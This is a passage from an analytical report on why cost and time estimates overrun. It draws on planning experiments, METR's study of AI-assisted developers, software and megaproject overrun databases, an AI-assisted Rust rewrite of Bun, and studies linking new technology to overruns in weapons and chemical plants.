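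Competent companies disagreed widely about how long ordinary work would take. Estimates for the project with the three-week deadline ranged from 17 to 1,160 hours, and the middle half fell between 134 and 347. The companies did not build the systems, so the experiment cannot show which estimates were more accurate.

Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen also describe a Norwegian public agency that announced an initial budget of €25 million and received bids close to that figure. The project cost about €80 million before the agency cancelled it. They blame anchoring, but bidders who want a contract also have a commercial reason to stay near the client's budget.

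Asking for a range instead of a single number only partly helps. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen report that when software professionals say they are 90 per cent sure of a range, the true figure falls outside it much more often than one time in ten. Customers may encourage ranges that are too narrow, since a garage that says a repair will take between one and ten hours sounds incompetent, even if that is its honest estimate.

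### Breaking a task into parts

Dividing a software task into smaller pieces tends to raise the total estimate. That helps if the original estimate was too low, which is common for large projects. But people tend to overestimate short tasks, so dividing a job they had already estimated well can make the total too high.

Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen point out in *When 2 + 2 should be 5* that estimates for the parts of a project can safely be added together only if they are averages. Adding up cautious limits gives a total that is too high. For example, each of the nine ordinary parts of the wristband has a 90 per cent chance of being finished within about 1.65 months. These limits add up to 14.8 months, but if the parts are independent, the team has a 90 per cent chance of finishing all nine within about 12.3 months, because they are very unlikely to all go badly at once.

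An estimate can also be affected by the one made just before it. In an experiment described in *Time Predictions*, professionals who had just estimated a large task gave a median of 195 hours for a medium-sized one, while those who had just estimated a small task gave 95 hours for the same work. The wristband team may have estimated nine one-month jobs just before the seizure predictor, which could partly explain why it allowed only three months for the predictor.

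Planning in short periods has a similar risk. Jørgensen and Halkjelsvik, in *The Effects of Request Formats on Judgment-based Effort Estimation*, found that software professionals gave much lower estimates when asked how much they could complete in a given number of hours than when asked how long the work would take. In one comparison, professionals thought they could finish about 20 per cent of a project in 20 hours, which implies 100 hours for the whole project, while others thought they could finish half of it in 100 hours, which implies 200. Teams that record how much they finished in previous weeks seem to avoid this problem and predict the next week fairly well.

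### Developers who thought AI had made them faster

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measured working time directly in an experiment reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code. The developers listed real bugs and features they wanted to work on, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI.

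A simulated coin flip then determined whether the developer could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. METR paid them $150 an hour. They completed 246 tasks averaging two hours each, reported their own working time and usually recorded their screens.

The developers in METR's study predicted that AI would cut their time by 24 per cent, but tasks took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed. After the study, they still believed that AI had cut their time by 20 per cent. METR also asked 34 economists and 54 machine learning experts for predictions, and offered to pay them for accuracy. The economists predicted a 39 per cent cut and the machine learning experts 38 per cent, so both groups were further off than the developers.

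A task that would take 100 minutes without AI would take about 119 minutes with it, but the developers' beliefs imply that it would take about 80. They had already finished the work they were judging, so uncertainty about the future can't explain their error.

The developers misjudged how AI would affect their completion times, but their forecasts were otherwise reasonable. Their predictions had a correlation of about 0.6 with actual times, and they slightly overestimated how long they would need without AI.

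The slowdown, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 2 to 39 per cent, is less certain than the gap between what the developers believed and what was measured. The developers were free to ignore the AI, and may have kept using it because it made the work feel easier. Critics objected that many of the developers were still learning Cursor, since only 44 per cent had used it before. Becker and colleagues found a similar slowdown among those with earlier Cursor experience, and no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. They also warned that AI might well speed up work on new or unfamiliar projects, where a programmer's own knowledge helps less.

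The 19 per cent figure is out of date because it describes tools from early 2025. In August 2025, METR began a second experiment with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). AI appeared to cut working time by 18 per cent for the ten developers who had taken part in the original study, with a range from a 38 per cent cut to a 9 per cent increase. For the 47 new developers, the estimated cut was 4 per cent, with a range from a 15 per cent cut to a 9 per cent increase.

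METR considered these figures unreliable because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50 per cent of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. The experiment therefore probably missed the people and tasks that AI helped most. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, and developers who ran several AI agents at once struggled to say how long each task had taken. METR thought AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026, but called its data very weak evidence of how much.

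Some developers in the second experiment reported very large speed-ups. They may have been right, but the first experiment showed that experienced people can be wrong even about whether a tool is making them faster or slower. A builder who believes AI has made the team faster should therefore time the work before shortening the schedule.

### Task length, chance and memory

Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen reviewed studies of time prediction and found no general tendency to underestimate. Predictions for short laboratory tasks were about right on average. Overruns were typical mainly in software projects of at least 100 hours, where the median overrun was about 20 per cent.

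The apparent link between a job's length and its overrun is partly a statistical artifact. Suppose ten equally skilled people do the same job, and each predicts 100 hours. Some will have bad luck and take 120. If a researcher sorts the results by actual time, the "long" jobs will all have been underestimated, even though every job was identical. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen compared 13 studies and found that all seven that measured size by actual time showed worse underestimation for larger tasks. Studies that measured size by predicted time found little or no underestimation for them.

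Experiments can avoid this problem by fixing the size of the task in advance. In one, people predicted how long they would take to count stacks of paper, and they were more optimistic about the taller stacks. Length therefore probably has a real effect, at least for small tasks. Nobody knows how much of the overrun on large projects this effect explains.

Regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme results to be followed by more ordinary ones, can explain why people who make unusually short predictions tend to overrun, since some of those predictions were short by accident. It cannot explain why the average student finished later than predicted, because Buehler and colleagues did not select students with short predictions, and accidental errors in both directions should roughly cancel.

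Faulty memory is another possible cause. Someone who remembers past jobs as shorter than they were will underestimate the next one even after thinking carefully about them. The METR developers' mistaken belief in a speed-up fits this explanation. The students who took the tutorial fit it less well, because they remembered usually finishing about a day before a deadline and then finished this assignment several days early. If memory is the problem, written records of past working times should help more than asking people to recall them.

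### The missing research step

Almost none of these tasks contained a research step. The students wrote essays and fixed bicycles, and the companies estimated ordinary business software. METR asked its developers to split any task that would take more than two hours. A psychology thesis comes closest, but the students made their predictions near the end of the project, when most of the uncertainty in the research had presumably gone.

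The experiments give a baseline for ordinary work. Average overrun factors ranged from about 1 to 1.8, and people were much too sure of their dates. The experiments don't measure how much an unsolved problem adds. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen found that errors are large mainly when people have little experience of the kind of work, which suggests that an unsolved problem could add considerably more, although inexperience is a different problem from having no known method.

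Deadlines may also work differently for research steps. About four in five of the students with deadlines for school assignments met them, even though most missed their own earlier predictions. They could catch up by working harder, but extra effort may not be enough to finish a research step.

A direct test would be difficult. Researchers would have to give volunteers problems that nobody had solved, wait years, and include those who never succeeded. They could use puzzles with hidden answers instead, but the volunteers would then know that a solution existed, which a team facing a true research step doesn't know.

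## Records of finished software and construction projects

Researchers have collected the budgets and final costs of thousands of projects, many of them far larger than any task in an experiment. Their databases don't record which projects contained a research step. Most of the work used known methods, so the records mainly show how wrong estimates are when somebody already knows how to do the job. But some projects were much less familiar to their builders than others, which gives a first hint of how much novelty adds to the error.

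### The Chaos report

The best-known figure on software overruns comes from The Standish Group's *CHAOS* (1995). Standish, an American research company, surveyed 365 IT managers about 8,380 applications. By its count, 16.2 per cent of projects finished on time and on budget with all their features, and companies cancelled 31.1 per cent. The other 52.7 per cent would "cost 189% of their original estimates".

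A project that costs 189 per cent of its estimate has overrun by 89 per cent. Yet the report also gives average overruns of 178 per cent for large companies, 182 for medium ones and 214 for small ones. In *How Large Are Software Cost Overruns?*, Jørgensen and Moløkken recalculated the average overrun from the report's own breakdown and got about 89 per cent. Half of the 50 web pages they sampled gave the overrun as 189 per cent. One project review excused an overrun of 146 per cent on the grounds that it was below the industry average.

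Even the lower figure is hard to trust. According to a later edition of the report, Standish had asked IT executives "to share failure stories", which is a poor way to find typical projects. The company refused to tell Jørgensen and Moløkken how it chose its sample, saying it would give away its business. The reported average overrun fell from 189 per cent in 1994 to 142 in 1996 and 69 in 1998, much faster than an industry is likely to improve. InfoQ reports that Standish's founder, Jim Johnson, was worried enough to leave the 1996 survey unpublished while the company looked for the cause. The share of failed projects had risen from 31 to 40 per cent between 1994 and 1996. If companies had begun cancelling their worst projects earlier, the average overrun could have fallen without any improvement in estimates.

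Eveleens and Verhoef, two Dutch researchers, objected in 2010 to Standish's definition of success. It penalises a project for exceeding its estimate but not for falling far below it, so a company can score well by padding every estimate. *How Common Is Cost Overrun and Cost Growth?*, a review of overrun studies, describes a Dutch organisation whose estimators tried to predict the maximum cost. Many of its 713 software projects came in under budget. Such an organisation would score very well on Standish's test even if its estimates were poor.

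### Typical software overruns

In *A Review of Surveys on Software Effort Estimation*, Moløkken and Jørgensen compared ten surveys, including Standish's. Between 60 and 80 per cent of projects ran over budget or finished late, and the average overrun in cost or effort was probably 30 to 40 per cent. That is not much more than the 25 per cent overrun that the wristband's nine ordinary parts would produce if the team added up the most likely times. Adding up most likely times could therefore explain a good part of the typical software overrun, without any unusual optimism.

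None of the surveys used a random sample, and reported response rates ranged from 22.5 to 51.4 per cent. Managers often described projects they had run themselves and may have played down the overruns.

In a Dutch survey, 28 per cent of all projects overran by at least 10 per cent, compared with 55 per cent of those that took more than 200 person-months. The survey sorted projects by the effort they actually used, so some of this difference is probably the statistical artifact that Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen identified. In an American survey, overruns were equally common among small, medium and large projects.

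### Fat tails in IT budgets

An average overrun of 30 or 40 per cent can hide a few projects with far larger ones. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) covers 5,392 IT projects that finished between 2002 and 2014. About half came from companies and half from US government agencies, through freedom of information requests. For the 4,677 projects with both an estimate and a final cost, the median overrun factor was 1.0 and the mean was 1.8. Bernhardsson's much smaller software data set had almost exactly the same median and mean.

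Above a factor of 2, the overruns fit a power law with an exponent of 2.3. Among projects that more than double their budgets, the share that exceed some larger factor x is then (x/2)^−1.3. So 41 per cent of them pass four times the budget, 12 per cent pass ten times and 5 per cent pass twenty times. The chance of doubling again is the same however large the overrun already is, so 41 per cent of the projects that pass four times the budget also pass eight.

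A power law of this kind has a finite mean only if its exponent is above 2, and a finite variance only if it is above 3. At an exponent of 2.3, projects that more than double their budgets cost on average 2 × 1.3/0.3, or 8.7, times their budgets. If these 495 projects, about 11 per cent of the total, average 8.7, the remaining 89 per cent must have finished roughly on budget on average. The whole average overrun then comes from about one project in nine, so adding 80 per cent to every IT budget would be wrong for nearly all of them.

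The infinite variance makes the average unreliable. One job budgeted at $1,500 cost $425,000, which alone adds 0.06 to the average of all 4,677 projects. A sample of fifty projects would probably contain nothing so extreme, so it would understate the risk.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues overstate the case when they go further and say that the average IT overrun does not exist. They base this on part of the far tail, where the fitted exponent falls below 2, which implies no finite mean. But their main fit has a finite mean, and real costs stay finite because funders eventually stop paying. The exponent is also hard to estimate. *Regression to the Tail* (2020), a study of Olympic budgets, lists a preliminary figure of 0.9 for IT. The paper appears to use a scale on which the exponent is one lower, so this corresponds to 1.9, and no finite mean. A modest change in the data or the method is enough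 to change whether the fitted mean for IT projects is finite.

The record leaves out cancelled projects, and only 29 of the 367 companies the researchers approached agreed to share data. Both gaps probably make IT projects look better than they are. Schedule overruns have a thinner tail than budget overruns. Among 962 projects with recorded dates, the tail exponent was 3.3, so only about 20 per cent of the projects in the tail that overrun by a given factor also overrun by twice that factor.

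Flyvbjerg and colleagues suspect that the extreme overruns come from connections between the parts of a system. They simulated projects with 300 parts, one of which had 75 others depending on it. In each of 5,000 runs, one part chosen at random went over budget and passed the same overrun to every part connected to it. The totals followed a power law with an exponent of 2.5. But the simulation let the first part overrun by up to 280 times its cost and passed that overrun on in full, so much of the extremeness came from the assumptions. The simulation does show that a fat tail can arise without a research step, and an unsolved part that many others depend on should make the tail fatter.

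### Whether estimates improve during a project

Many software managers expect their estimates to become more accurate as work proceeds, an idea known as the cone of uncertainty. Early estimates might be wrong by a factor of four in either direction, and the range narrows towards the finish. Barry Boehm, a pioneer of software cost estimation, published such ranges in 1981. *The Cone of Uncertainty* quotes a footnote in which Boehm says they "have been determined subjectively", so they were expert judgement rather than measurements.

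Little (2006), in *Schedule estimation and uncertainty surrounding the cone of uncertainty*, used schedule records from Landmark Graphics, a software company in Houston, to check the idea that estimates become more certain as a project proceeds. On average, the 106 projects took twice as long as estimated, and the worst overran by almost 700 per cent. The range of uncertainty stayed nearly the same throughout a project. The records cover only one company.

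Large capital projects seem to follow the cone of uncertainty. The studies in *How Common Is Cost Overrun and Cost Growth?* show that later estimates vary less than earlier ones, because engineers settle the design before most of the building starts. Software teams often keep changing requirements until late in the work. This suggests that an estimate improves when somebody resolves an uncertainty, and that time spent on other parts doesn't help. If the wristband team finishes all nine ordinary parts but makes no progress on the predictor, it is 90 per cent done by count but knows hardly more about its launch date than at the start.

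### Construction, from nuclear waste to solar farms

Flyvbjerg's database at Oxford covers many other kinds of project. *The Oxford Olympics Study 2024* (2024) gives average inflation-adjusted cost overruns for 25 types, including these.

| Project type | Projects | Average overrun | On or under budget | More than 50% over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear waste storage | 23 | 238% | 9% | 48% |
| Olympic Games | 23 | 159% | 0% | 78% |
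| Nuclear power | 196 | 120% | 3% | 55% |
| IT | 5,403 | 73% | 59% | 18% |
| Dams | 334 | 71% | 26% | 35% |
| Aerospace | 97 | 60% | 9% | 42% |
| Rail | 540 | 34% | 29% | 25% |
| Roads | 2,250 | 16% | 42% | 9% |
| Wind power | 82 | 13% | 45% | 7% |
| Solar power | 41 | 1% | 61% | 0% |

The average overruns for IT and aerospace projects are fairly close, but IT results are more spread out and aerospace results are more biased toward overruns. Most IT projects met their budgets and a few exceeded them enormously, while nine in ten aerospace projects went over.

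One widely repeated figure does not show such differences. *Why do large projects go over budget?*, published in strategy+business, quotes Flyvbjerg's finding that 91.5 per cent of projects go over budget, over schedule or both. That measure counts a project as a failure if it meets its budget but opens a month late.

Grist's *Wind and solar are much less financially risky than other power projects* describes a study by Sovacool and colleagues of 401 electricity projects in 57 countries. More than three-quarters overran. The average overrun was 117 per cent for nuclear reactors, 71 per cent for dams, 8 per cent for wind farms and 1 per cent for solar farms. The Oxford data rank these types in the same order. Some of the figures are so close to Oxford's that the two databases may share projects, which would make this study weaker confirmation of the Oxford results.

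### Repeated work and one-off work

The usual explanation for this ranking is repetition. The Economist's *Why do big projects go wrong* (2023) points out that builders assemble solar and wind farms from standard parts, while nuclear power stations and Olympic Games are huge one-off projects. A crew that has installed a hundred solar panels knows quite well how long the next ten thousand will take.

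Older data show the same pattern. Among 189 public projects in the United States and elsewhere that Merewitz studied in 1973, highways overran by an average of 26 per cent, and one-of-a-kind projects, such as research facilities and sports arenas, by 114 per cent. *How Common Is Cost Overrun and Cost Growth?* reports that the buildings most likely to overrun in Swedish municipalities are fire stations, town halls and stadiums. These are familiar types of building, but a small town may plan only one fire station in a generation, so its planners are new to the task each time.

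Repetition can't be the whole explanation. *Should we build more large dams?* (2014) covers 245 dams and reports an average overrun of 11 per cent in North America and 104 per cent elsewhere, though the basic technology was much the same. North American firms had advised on three-quarters of the dams, and may have based their forecasts on the easier conditions at home. Nuclear power stations also overrun badly, despite almost two hundred recorded attempts. Solar farms are quick to build, and costs tend to grow more on longer projects even after correcting for inflation, so some of the credit given to repetition may belong to speed.

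The fixed opening date partly explains the Olympic figures. When a problem arises, the organisers cannot delay the opening or drop an event, so they spend more. *The Oxford Olympics Study 2024* also notes that each host city starts as a beginner. But venues such as swimming pools are known to be buildable, and the cities finished every one of these Games. Extra money can usually get a one-off project like this finished because it still consists of execution steps, but money cannot be relied on to finish a research step.

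The Sydney Opera House was a one-off building whose plan contained an unsolved research step. Its promoters signed contracts before anyone knew how to build Jørn Utzon's design. Pre-stressed concrete could not support it, so engineers had to develop new techniques during construction. The building opened about ten years late and cost 14 times the original estimate, before adjusting for inflation. This is a single case, remembered partly because the overrun was so large, but 1,300 per cent is far outside the range for ordinary public buildings.

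Even so, the team succeeded, as construction teams nearly always do. According to *How Common Is Cost Overrun and Cost Growth?*, companies often abandon software and research projects, but hardly anyone leaves a bridge unfinished. The construction records are therefore very useful for estimating how much a difficult project will cost, but they help very little in estimating the chance that it will fail.

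Builders often say that their project is unique when it isn't. *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022) calls this uniqueness bias and argues that it stops managers from learning from other projects. According to *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why* (2014), managers who see their projects as unique perform significantly worse. *Quality Control and Due Diligence in Project Management* (2013) argues that a railway can be physically unlike any other and still be statistically similar, because railways as a group tend to cost more and carry fewer passengers than planned. This argument works well for railways but is less convincing for a project with an unsolved problem, because there may be no group with a known failure rate to compare it with.

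### Why the first figure is too low

Some estimates are low on purpose. *The Oxford Olympics Study 2024* cites research showing that the International Olympic Committee pressed the organisers of the Tokyo Games to publish budgets below the experts' forecasts. Project teams may also understate a first estimate to get permission to study an idea, or to help a contractor win the work. Often they believe in the project but can't yet prove its merits.

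Honest estimators can produce the same result. Many dislike putting their names to guesswork, so they leave out items they aren't sure will be necessary. They may also base their estimates on the simplest solution, hoping it will work. Both habits matter especially for research steps, because the most uncertain item in the plan may then get little or no budget.

A long record of overruns does not prove that planners were deceitful. Overruns in the IT database did not shrink between 2002 and 2014, but even honest planners won't learn from their mistakes if they think every project is unique. Selection also produces overruns without dishonesty. Every project in these databases won approval, and projects with accidentally low estimates are more likely to win it, as Smith and Winkler's calculations imply.

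Some cost overruns come from sensible changes in scope. Of the eleven hydroelectric stations the Swedish State Power Board built around the time of the first oil crisis, the four with the largest overruns were all designed before it. When energy prices rose, the board redesigned stations to use more of the water, which cost more but was worthwhile at the new prices. Environmental and safety standards had also become stricter. The original budgets were therefore wrong as forecasts, but they could have been wrong even if the planners were competent and honest.

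Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui, who prefer the contract budget as a baseline, reject the idea that builders routinely deceive. They attribute much of the cost growth to changes in scope after the early estimate, and they question the data behind Flyvbjerg's averages. Measuring from the contract leaves out that growth, but neither baseline shows what caused it.

The choice of baseline may explain some odd results in older studies. In a 1985 study of Turkish public construction, overruns averaged 111 per cent in data from public agencies and 11 per cent in data from a private contractor. If the contractor measured from the signed contract, most of the growth had already happened by then. Many studies don't state which estimate they used, so comparing their averages is risky.

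Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui have a fair point about motive, because an overrun alone isn't evidence that anyone lied. But for an outsider who relied on the first announcement, growth from scope changes is still part of the error.

### Whether ignorance helps

In *Development Projects Observed* (1967), the economist Albert Hirschman partly defended low estimates on the grounds that accurate ones would have stopped some very good projects from starting. He argued that planners underestimate both the difficulties of a project and their own ability to solve them. Because of what he called the "hiding hand", planners don't see the difficulties until it is too late to turn back, and they then find solutions they would never otherwise have looked for.

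The Sydney Opera House fits Hirschman's hiding hand principle well. Its promoters might not have dared to choose Utzon's sketch if they had foreseen the technical problems, and the building now attracts more than seven million visitors a year. But Hirschman drew the principle from only eleven projects. Flyvbjerg and Sunstein tested it in 2016 on a much larger sample. If the hiding hand usually helps, projects that cost more than expected should also deliver larger benefits than expected. They found that this was rare, and that planners had more often been too optimistic about both costs and benefits.

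This evidence is strong for dams and railways, whose benefits are limited, since a railway can carry only so many passengers. It is weaker for research, where one success might make up for many failures. Hirschman's "hiding hand" argument may well hold for some inventions, but it gives outsiders no reason to believe the builder's completion date, because it applies only when the estimate is wrong.

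### A software rewrite with AI agents

The IT database ends in 2014, and most of the software surveys are decades old. Some programming has become much faster since then. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes moving Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days, with one engineer supervising Anthropic's model Claude. Bun had about 535,000 lines of Zig, so the rewrite covered almost 50,000 lines a day. If the team had budgeted a year, its overrun factor would have been about 0.03.

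Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, who used a version of Claude that was not yet public, so this favourable account comes from an interested party. But the result does work. Willison (2026) found 563 Rust file names inside the released copy of Anthropic's coding tool and concluded that the new version was running on millions of devices.

Few programming jobs require less research than a rewrite, because the old program already does what the new one should do and its tests show whether each piece behaves correctly. freek.dev's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* describes the work as mechanical and driven by those tests, and notes that the team avoided a year-long freeze on new features. The agents could test each attempt and try again without asking anyone what the program was for. Even with a complete specification, Sumner misjudged the job. When the code still had more than 16,000 compiler errors,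 Sumner told other programmers that there was a very high chance of throwing it all away, and later admitted not having expected it to work so soon.

One rewrite can't replace the old averages, especially since people tend to write about rewrites that went unusually well. Other parts of the work did not speed up as much. According to Willison, Sumner had been promising a blog post about the rewrite since 9 May and published it on 8 July, so the post took far longer to appear than the program. Depending on an AI model also brings a new kind of delay. Gergely reports in *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that the model Sumner had used was unavailable for a time because of US export controls.

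The old averages may no longer fit fully specified programming. A builder who estimates such work from past experience may finish far ahead of schedule, and an outsider who adds the traditional 30 or 40 per cent would then make the forecast worse. The effect is smaller on a plan with a research step. In the known-rate example, the wristband's ordinary parts took about 11 months on average and the predictor took 40. If AI agents did the ordinary parts ten times faster, the plan's average would fall from about 51 months to 41, unless they also sped up the search for a way to predict seizures.

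## Studies that measured how new the technology was

Nuclear power stations overrun far more than solar farms, but the two differ in too many ways for the comparison to show how much of the gap comes from new technology. A few researchers have measured novelty directly, by asking engineers how much of each project was new or by recording how mature its technology was when work began. They then compared these measurements with how closely each project kept to its budget.

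### Twenty-two American weapon systems

Marshall and Meckling studied 22 military aircraft and missiles. For each one, they divided the latest estimate of its average production cost by the earliest estimate they could find. The ratios ranged from 1 to 57.6 and averaged 6.5.

A little of this growth came from inflation and more of it from smaller orders. The average cost of a weapon falls as a factory makes more of them, so when the military cut an order, each weapon cost more than the original estimate had assumed. Two analysts separately corrected the figures for both effects, because the corrections required considerable judgement. One got an average factor of 3.2 and the other 2.4. Marshall and Meckling call these increases of 240 to 300 per cent, which is much the same mistake as in the Chaos report. A factor of 2.4 is an increase of only 140 per cent.

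Technical experts then sorted the systems by how large a technical advance each one attempted. The table combines the two analysts' corrected figures.

| Technical advance | Systems | Average cost factor | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 6 | 1.3–1.4 | 0.8 and 2.0 |
| Medium | 6 | 1.7–1.8 | 0.6 and 2.8 |
| Large | 10 | 3.4–5.0 | 0.8 and 14.7 |

Transport and tanker aircraft, which mostly used engines already flying in other planes, averaged 1.2. Missiles, which needed computers to steer them without a pilot and often had unfamiliar kinds of engine, averaged between 4.1 and 6.4. The figure for transports may be a little low, because the Air Force could buy commercial planes instead and had no reason to develop a transport that cost far more.

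Of the ten systems with large advances, four ended up within about 20 per cent of their estimates, while the other six cost at least 2.7 times theirs. For three of the four accurate ones, the earliest surviving estimate dated from fairly late in development, when the designers already knew much more. Without those three, the average factor for large advances rises to between 4.4 and 6.7.

Marshall and Meckling warned that multiplying every estimate by a standard factor would remove the bias but leave a large error. If an official had multiplied all ten estimates for large advances by 3.4, the lower of the two averages, then on the same analyst's figures the budget would have been more than four times what the cheapest system needed and only half of what the most expensive one needed. This method works much better for small advances, where multiplying the estimates by 1.4 would have left every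 budget between 30 per cent too low and 75 per cent too high.

The probability models predicted the wider spread for plans with a research step. They did not imply that the typical project would overrun more, but here the median factor rose from about 1.5 for small advances to between 3.3 and 4.2 for large ones. Marshall and Meckling considered this the main puzzle, since they expected uncertainty to appear more as variation than as consistent bias. They attributed much of the bias to contractors' incentives to bid low.

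Schedules slipped less than costs. In the ten systems with usable dates, development took on average 1.5 times as long as predicted, a delay of two years, with factors ranging from 1.1 to 2.5. Marshall and Meckling chose dates that made the errors look as small as was reasonable. Funding shortfalls against the plan caused none of the ten delays.

The sample was small. Some programmes were unfinished or cancelled, so their "latest" cost was an estimate and may have been too low. The experts may also have known which programmes had gone badly when they rated the programmes' novelty, which could have inflated the link between novelty and overruns.

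### Forty chemical plants

Two decades later, RAND tested the same idea on private industry. The US Department of Energy wanted to know how far to trust cost estimates for plants that would make fuel from coal and oil shale. Too few such plants existed to study, so *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants* (Merrow, Phillips and Myers, 1981) used records collected from 34 chemical, oil, minerals and engineering companies. Its cost analysis covered 106 estimates for 40 plants, most of which used some technology new to commercial production.

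The researchers divided each estimate by the plant's actual cost, so a ratio of 0.5 means the plant cost twice its estimate. They considered using the inverse, the overrun factor, but a few very low estimates would have dominated the results.

| When the company made the estimate | Estimates | Average share of actual cost | One standard deviation either side | Range the industry expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
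| During research | 7 | 49% | 27–72% | 60–140% |
| Between research and project definition | 18 | 62% | 40–85% | 70–130% |
| After project definition | 30 | 78% | 63–92% | 80–120% |
| With at least 30% of engineering done | 27 | 83% | 71–95% | 90–110% |
| With engineering nearly complete | 24 | 93% | 85–101% | 95–105% |

Project definition is the stage at which a company chooses a site, lays out the plant and lists the main equipment. The average estimate was too low at every stage. Companies already assumed that early estimates were rough, but they expected the errors to fall equally on both sides of the true cost. A manager who added 40 per cent to a research-stage estimate of $100 million would have set aside $140 million for a plant that typically cost about $200 million.

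Outside causes together explained only about a quarter of the average shortfall, though many people in the industry blamed inflation, new regulations, strikes and bad weather. Merrow and colleagues asked each company what such events had cost, and also adjusted for changes in what the plant was meant to produce. The percentages in the table already exclude the effect of wrong inflation forecasts, which affected nine in ten plants and so were easy to blame.

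The remaining three-quarters came from the projects themselves. Merrow and colleagues argue that no analysis of a new process catches every problem, and that the fixes nearly always add something. The plant may need another unit to remove impurities, corrosion-resistant metal, or more storage to keep running during breakdowns. This may help solve Marshall and Meckling's puzzle. If an estimator prices the simplest design that might work, most technical surprises will raise the cost, even when nobody is bidding low.

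### Working out the overrun from a plant's features

Merrow and colleagues then looked for the features that best predicted the ratio of estimated to actual cost. They settled on five, all of which a company can measure early in a project:

- **New technology:** the percentage of the estimated cost that goes on technology nobody has used commercially.
- **Impurities:** engineers' rating, from 0 to 5, of how much trouble unwanted chemicals caused during development.
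- **Complexity:** the number of linked process steps in the plant.
- **Inclusiveness:** the percentage of three easily forgotten items that the estimate covers. The items are land, initial stocks and parts, and staff costs before opening.
- **Project definition:** a score from 2, for a fully engineered plant on a well-surveyed site, to 8, for a plant with no site and almost no engineering.

The formula starts at 1.122 and adds or subtracts an amount for each feature. Poor project definition has a larger effect if the process is still in research, so that feature has two coefficients. In the table, both plants have six process steps, an estimate that covers one of the three items, and a definition score of 6. The conventional plant uses a proven process and no new technology. The pioneer plant's process is still in research, new technology makes up half its cost, and its impurity score is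 4.

| Feature | Coefficient | Conventional plant | Pioneer plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | – | 1.122 | 1.122 |
| New technology (0% and 50%) | −0.00297 | 0 | −0.149 |
| Impurities (0 and 4) | −0.02125 | 0 | −0.085 |
| Complexity (6) | −0.01137 | −0.068 | −0.068 |
| Inclusiveness (33%) | +0.00111 | +0.037 | +0.037 |
| Definition (6), proven process | −0.04011 | −0.241 | – |
| Definition (6), process in research | −0.06361 | – | −0.382 |
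| **Estimate ÷ actual cost** | | **0.85** | **0.48** |
| **Overrun factor** | | **1.18** | **2.1** |

The conventional plant should cost 1.18 times its estimate and the pioneer plant 2.1 times. The new equipment accounts for only part of the difference. Nearly two-fifths of it arises because a vague plan raises costs more when the process is still in research. Engineers can fill in a vague plan for a familiar plant from experience, but nobody has that experience with a new process.

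The company can reduce the error before it builds anything. If it takes the pioneer process out of research by proving it on a large scale, and does enough site work and engineering to lower the definition score to 3, the formula gives a ratio of 0.74. The actual cost should then be only 1.36 times a new estimate made at that point, even though the plant still contains just as much commercially unproven technology as before.

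The formula accounts for 83 per cent of the variation among the 106 estimates, with a standard error of 0.083 in the ratio. That error matters more for the pioneer plant, where one standard error either side gives overrun factors from 1.8 to 2.6, compared with 1.07 to 1.30 for the conventional plant.

The formula is close to useless for a plan that consists mostly of research steps, because its margin of error is too wide. For a ten-step plant made entirely of unproven technology, with the worst scores for impurities, inclusiveness and definition, and a process still in research, the predicted ratio is 0.10. That means an overrun factor of about 10, but the range within one standard error is 6 to 76.

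Even for ordinary pioneer plants, the formula probably looks more accurate than it is, because Merrow and colleagues chose these features after trying many others and measured the fit on the same plants they had used to build the formula. Most plants also supplied several estimates, which are not independent of one another. Merrow and colleagues advised companies to fit a similar formula to their own past projects, and warned that anyone using theirs would face a larger error on a new plant. They also warned that some companies had already started adding an allowance based on the study, so an outsider who applied the formula to those companies' estimates would count the same overrun twice.

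The plants are important evidence because their owners were mostly spending their own money. A chemical company that underestimates its own plant pays the difference, unlike a weapons contractor on a cost-plus contract. Some bias remained, since employees may want their favourite project approved. Merrow and colleagues left out estimates that managers had sent back as too high, and reported that the reduced figures were routinely even further from the actual cost. But the pattern was much the same in two quite different industries, with new technology roughly doubling the overrun factor in the worked example and large advances at least doubling it in the weapons data. Incentives to bid low are therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

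### Plants that were finished but did not work

A plant is complete in budget records once the builders leave, even if it does not work, so Merrow and colleagues also measured how much 43 of the plants produced between seven and twelve months after start-up. Companies usually planned on at least 85 per cent of the design capacity. Half the plants missed that target, and nearly a quarter produced less than half of their capacity. Owners later lowered the official capacity of many of these, and most reported losing money on them.

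The nine plants with no new process steps averaged 94 per cent of their capacity, and the others averaged 66 per cent. In a second formula, each new step reduced output by almost 10 percentage points, after allowing for three other features. Output was also lower in plants that processed solids, plants that had trouble handling waste, and plants whose engineers had to calculate heat and material flows from theory because they had no figures from an earlier plant.

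The number of new steps predicted output much better than their share of the cost did. Merrow and colleagues attribute this to the steps' dependence on one another. If any step fails, the whole plant may stop, however little that step cost. Likewise, the seizure predictor could be a small part of the wristband's budget and still determine whether the product works.

Plants that produced less than 40 per cent of their capacity typically had four or more new steps. In many cases the company could have introduced the new steps one at a time, in separate plants, but chose to combine them. In both formulas, technology counted as proven only after commercial use, and Merrow and colleagues concluded that success at a smaller scale, such as in a pilot plant, was not enough.

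### Technology readiness in later weapons programmes

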